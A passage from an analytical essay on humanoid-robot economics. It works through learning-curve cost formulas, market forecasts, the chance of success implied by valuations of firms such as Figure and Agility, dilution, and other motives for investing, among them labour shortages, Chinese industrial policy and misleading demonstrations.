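$$C_n = C_1\, n^{\log_2(1-\ell)}$$

Here *C*ₙ is the cost of the *n*th robot. If ℓ is 15%, cutting the cost from $150,000 to $50,000 takes almost seven doublings, or about 110 times the production so far. A maker that had built 1,000 robots would have to build about 110,000, a little more than Figure hopes to make at BotQ in four years. The multiple would be 30 if ℓ were 20%, and almost 1,400 if it were 10%. Nobody yet has enough production data to know which rate applies to humanoids.

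McKinsey recommends ways to speed this up. A maker could combine each joint's motor, gearbox, sensor and electronics in one sealed unit, use the same few units throughout the body, and remove brackets and cables. It could also choose the joints, strength, sensors and computer to suit early jobs such as carrying totes, without paying for abilities that only later jobs will need. Designing for early jobs saves money by making the robot less general, which weakens the reason for building a humanoid.

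Asplund reports that China controls 63% of the key components, and that robots built with Chinese parts cost 65% less. That saving would reduce the price of the $100,000 robot in the example to $35,000 and its hourly cost from $23 to about $15. Asplund also expects the United States to restrict Chinese-made humanoids in sensitive industries, which would protect American makers from some Chinese competition.

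Cheaper hardware can reduce costs only so far. If actuators make up 35% of the parts cost, halving their price cuts the total by less than a fifth. Upkeep and supervision costs don't automatically fall with the robot's price. In the example they come to $25,000 a year, so even a free robot would cost $10 per human-equivalent hour. Once hardware is fairly cheap, makers can save customers more by making the robot faster and more independent.

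Lower costs also don't guarantee higher profits. Unitree cut its prices while increasing its margin, but a buyer's market could develop once many companies sell similar machines. *Robots* (2026), an analysis by the investment firm Activant Capital, warns that Chinese competitors can copy hardware at a fraction of the cost. Its main example is iRobot, which went bankrupt despite the Roomba's success.

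### What the forecasts of demand assume

Goldman Sachs forecast in 2024 that the humanoid market would reach $38 billion by 2035, with about 1.4 million robots shipped that year. That works out at about $27,000 each, close to what Unitree already charged in 2025. Morgan Stanley forecast in 2025 that there would be about a billion humanoids in 2050 and $5 trillion of yearly revenue, including repairs and support. That is $5,000 a year for each robot in use. Bank of America, also in 2025, predicted 3 billion humanoids by 2060.

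The two largest forecasts depend on different customers. Morgan Stanley expects about 90% of the billion robots it forecasts to do industrial and commercial work, so its forecast depends mainly on whether robots can do that work for less than human wages. Bank of America expects most robots to be in homes, where they would have to be safe around children and affordable for ordinary families. Poor factory sales would therefore seriously undermine Morgan Stanley's forecast but affect Bank of America's much less.

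Goldman Sachs's forecast is the easiest to check so far. Going from about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 to 1.4 million in 2035 requires growth of about 56% a year. Shipments passed 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research figures in HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*, so growth is well ahead of that pace. But theme parks, shops and other public venues accounted for most of the recent increase, and it isn't clear how much demand there is for robots that entertain.

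Companies' own forecasts have been less accurate. Tesla planned to make about 5,000 Optimus robots in 2025 and shipped about 150, according to Activant Capital. Asplund lists a Tesla target of 50,000 to 100,000 for 2026, but in December 2026 HumanoidMegaHub reported that Optimus would ship in 2027. 1X took more than 10,000 orders for NEO in the first week and planned to deliver in 2026, but by late August it had not delivered any to consumers. NEURA Robotics still aims to make several million robots by 2030.

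Figure's case for making a million robots a year, as presented in Sourcery's *Brett Adcock, CEO of Figure*, starts from an even bigger number: human labour is said to account for about half of the world's economic output. That is an upper limit on what robots could replace, not a forecast, because it includes the pay of lawyers and programmers. Revenue would also be lower than the wages replaced if robots were cheaper than workers, since a robot that does a job for half the wage brings in only half as much money.

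Activant Capital works backwards from Figure's $39 billion valuation, assuming that the company goes public in 2028 or 2029 at 15 times its yearly revenue. To be worth $39 billion then, Figure would need $2.6 billion a year in revenue, or about 215,000 robots rented out at $1,000 a month. Figure's factory, BotQ, was making one robot an hour, which would be 8,760 a year if it never stopped.

The number of robots Figure would need depends heavily on the rent and the target valuation. At $12,000 a year, the example robot would rent for less than $5 per human-equivalent hour, so the customer would get nearly all the benefit. At Agility's planned rent, Figure would need only about 25,000 robots to support a $39 billion valuation. But if the company were worth $39 billion in 2028, the 2025 investors would have earned no return. For them to earn 30% a year for three years, it would have to be worth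 about $86 billion, which would require about 470,000 robots at $12,000 a year.

### The odds implied by a price

An investor can pay a high price for a company that will probably fail, as long as success would be valuable enough. If failure is worth nothing, the chance of success has to be at least

$$p = \frac{V_0\,(1+r)^T}{V_s}$$

where *V*₀ is today's valuation, *r* is the yearly return the investor wants, *T* is the number of years and *V*ₛ is what the company would be worth if it succeeded.

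At a valuation of $2.5 billion, Agility needs an expected value of about $20 billion in 2034 to return 30% a year, because eight years at that rate multiplies money by about 8.2. If success means being worth $100 billion, its chance of success must be at least 20%. The table shows the same calculation for other companies.

| Company | Expected value needed after eight years | Chance needed if success is worth $100 billion | Chance needed if success is worth $500 billion |
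|---|---|---|---|
| Figure | $318 billion | Impossible | 64% |
| Skild AI | $114 billion | Impossible | 23% |
| Agile Robots | $69 billion | 69% | 14% |
| Apptronik | $45 billion | 45% | 9% |
| Agility | $20 billion | 20% | 4% |
| Humanoid | $11 billion | 11% | 2% |

Activant Capital puts FANUC, the world's largest maker of industrial robots, at about $36 billion. A $100 billion company would be worth nearly three times as much, and a $500 billion company about fourteen times as much. Agility's valuation makes sense if it has only a modest chance of reaching $100 billion, but Figure's requires better than even odds of reaching $500 billion, which is very hard to justify from what its robots have done so far.

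The assumed 30% return is high. Venture capitalists often set a target like that for the companies that succeed, but expect a lower average return because others will fail. With an expected return of 15% a year, Agility would need about an 8% chance of reaching $100 billion, and Figure a 24% chance of reaching $500 billion.

Delay, by contrast, raises the chance of success that investors need. If Agility took 12 years to succeed instead of eight, the 30% return would require a 58% chance of reaching $100 billion. Delay hurt investors in self-driving cars. Activant Capital notes that General Motors' Cruise lost more than $10 billion and that Ford wrote off $2.7 billion when Argo AI closed. Waymo eventually proved that the technology worked, but that took more than a decade, and most of the investors had backed other companies.

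The formula also ignores dilution, which happens when a company sells new shares and each existing share becomes a smaller part of the company. This seems to have happened to SoftBank's stake in Boston Dynamics. In 2021, SoftBank kept 20% of the company, a stake worth about $220 million at a valuation of about $1.1 billion. By 2026 the company's value had tripled, growing about 25% a year, but SoftBank's share had shrunk to 9.65%, for which it got $325 million. If SoftBank sold no shares and put in no money in between, it earned about 8% a year. If Agility's shareholders were diluted as much, their share would roughly halve, and they would need a 41% chance of a $100 billion success instead of 20%.

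Some investors reduce their risk by paying in stages, so they can stop if progress is poor. Tech Times' *Neura Robotics Raises Up to $1.4 Billion* (2026) reports that Neura gets the full amount only if it meets certain milestones. Private investors may also have the right to get their money back before other shareholders do, which makes investing at a high headline valuation less risky than it looks.

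Each of these bets could be reasonable alone, but together they would need a large market to pay off. To give every investor 30% a year, the ten companies would need a combined expected value of about $800 billion in eight years. If investors then valued them at five times revenue, they would need about $160 billion in combined yearly sales. That is more than four times Goldman Sachs's forecast for all humanoids in 2035, and slightly more than the $153 billion Activant Capital expects for the entire robotics market in 2030. Activant's forecast assumes that 12% of business investment goes to automation and 15% of that to robots. Model makers could also sell outside the humanoid market, but Tesla and the Chinese makers will compete for sales too.

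### Other reasons to invest

Some of the investment is a response to labour shortages and doesn't depend on a general-purpose body. Activant Capital counts 380,000 unfilled manufacturing jobs in the United States and expects a shortfall of about 2.7 million workers by 2035. The present shortage isn't large compared with the valuations, since the 215,000 robots Figure would need are equivalent to more than half of those vacancies.

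If humanoids failed, employers would still need the work done, and much of this money could move to specialised machines. Activant Capital already favours companies that make them. One of its examples is the LaserWeeder, which a tractor pulls across a field. Its cameras find weeds and its lasers kill 100,000 of them an hour, whereas a humanoid would have to bend down and pull them out.

Chinese industrial policy is another source of money. McKinsey describes a government road map that called for a complete humanoid industry by 2025, along with support for component makers and for trials in factories and logistics centres. Chinese companies launched more than 35 humanoid models in 2024. In November 2025 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main planning agency, warned of a bubble because more than 150 companies were making humanoids and many of the products were very similar.

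Governments can sustain investment for some time after private investors lose interest, because they may care about jobs, exports and technical skills as well as profit. If the general-purpose thesis failed, factories that make motors, gears and sensors could sell to makers of other robots, but companies that only assemble humanoids would be in much more trouble.

Demonstrations also attract investors, but they can mislead them about how widely robots are used. Fortune (2025) found that Adcock's public statements about Figure's work at BMW differed from BMW's account. 周 (2026), in *390亿美元，全球具身智能顶流Figure的三重泡沫*, summarises a later Forbes investigation, which found that Adcock had spoken of a fleet when one robot was working and another took over while it charged. A video from June 2026 showed four robots at the plant, but BMW said only one had done the work, and Figure had sent five to ten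 employees to help with filming. BMW did confirm the total of about 90,000 parts, so the work was real, but on a smaller scale than the publicity implied.

According to the same article, Figure's 2025 round set aside $1.2 billion for two little-known venture firms that didn't have enough money of their own. The firms raised it through investment pools that held only Figure shares, and one accepted as little as $100,000 from each investor. The valuation rested partly on fleets for BMW and UPS that Figure had not yet deployed. People who invest through single-company pools usually have less chance to inspect the robots than a carmaker does. Investors attracted by a good video would probably pull out quickly if customers stopped buying.

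Large technology investors also fear missing the next platform. Activant Capital compares Physical Intelligence to Android, which Google bought for $50 million in 2005, before most people had seen a smartphone. Android became the world's most widely used phone software. But Physical Intelligence's investors value the company at more than 200 times what Google paid for Android, so the valuation already includes much of the gain from a similar success.

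SoftBank may feel this fear more than most. It launched the humanoid Pepper in 2014, made about 27,000 and stopped production in 2020, then sold control of Boston Dynamics the next year. It has now led the latest funding rounds at Skild AI and Agile Robots, in addition to its talks with 1X. If general-purpose software succeeds but the human shape doesn't, Skild AI could still do well. Some investors are already backing robots that look less like people. Zhou Xian, the chief executive of Genesis AI, said "I don't understand why robots need a head" (Dina, 2026, *Genesis AI raises $500m at a $3.5bn valuation for its Eno robot*).
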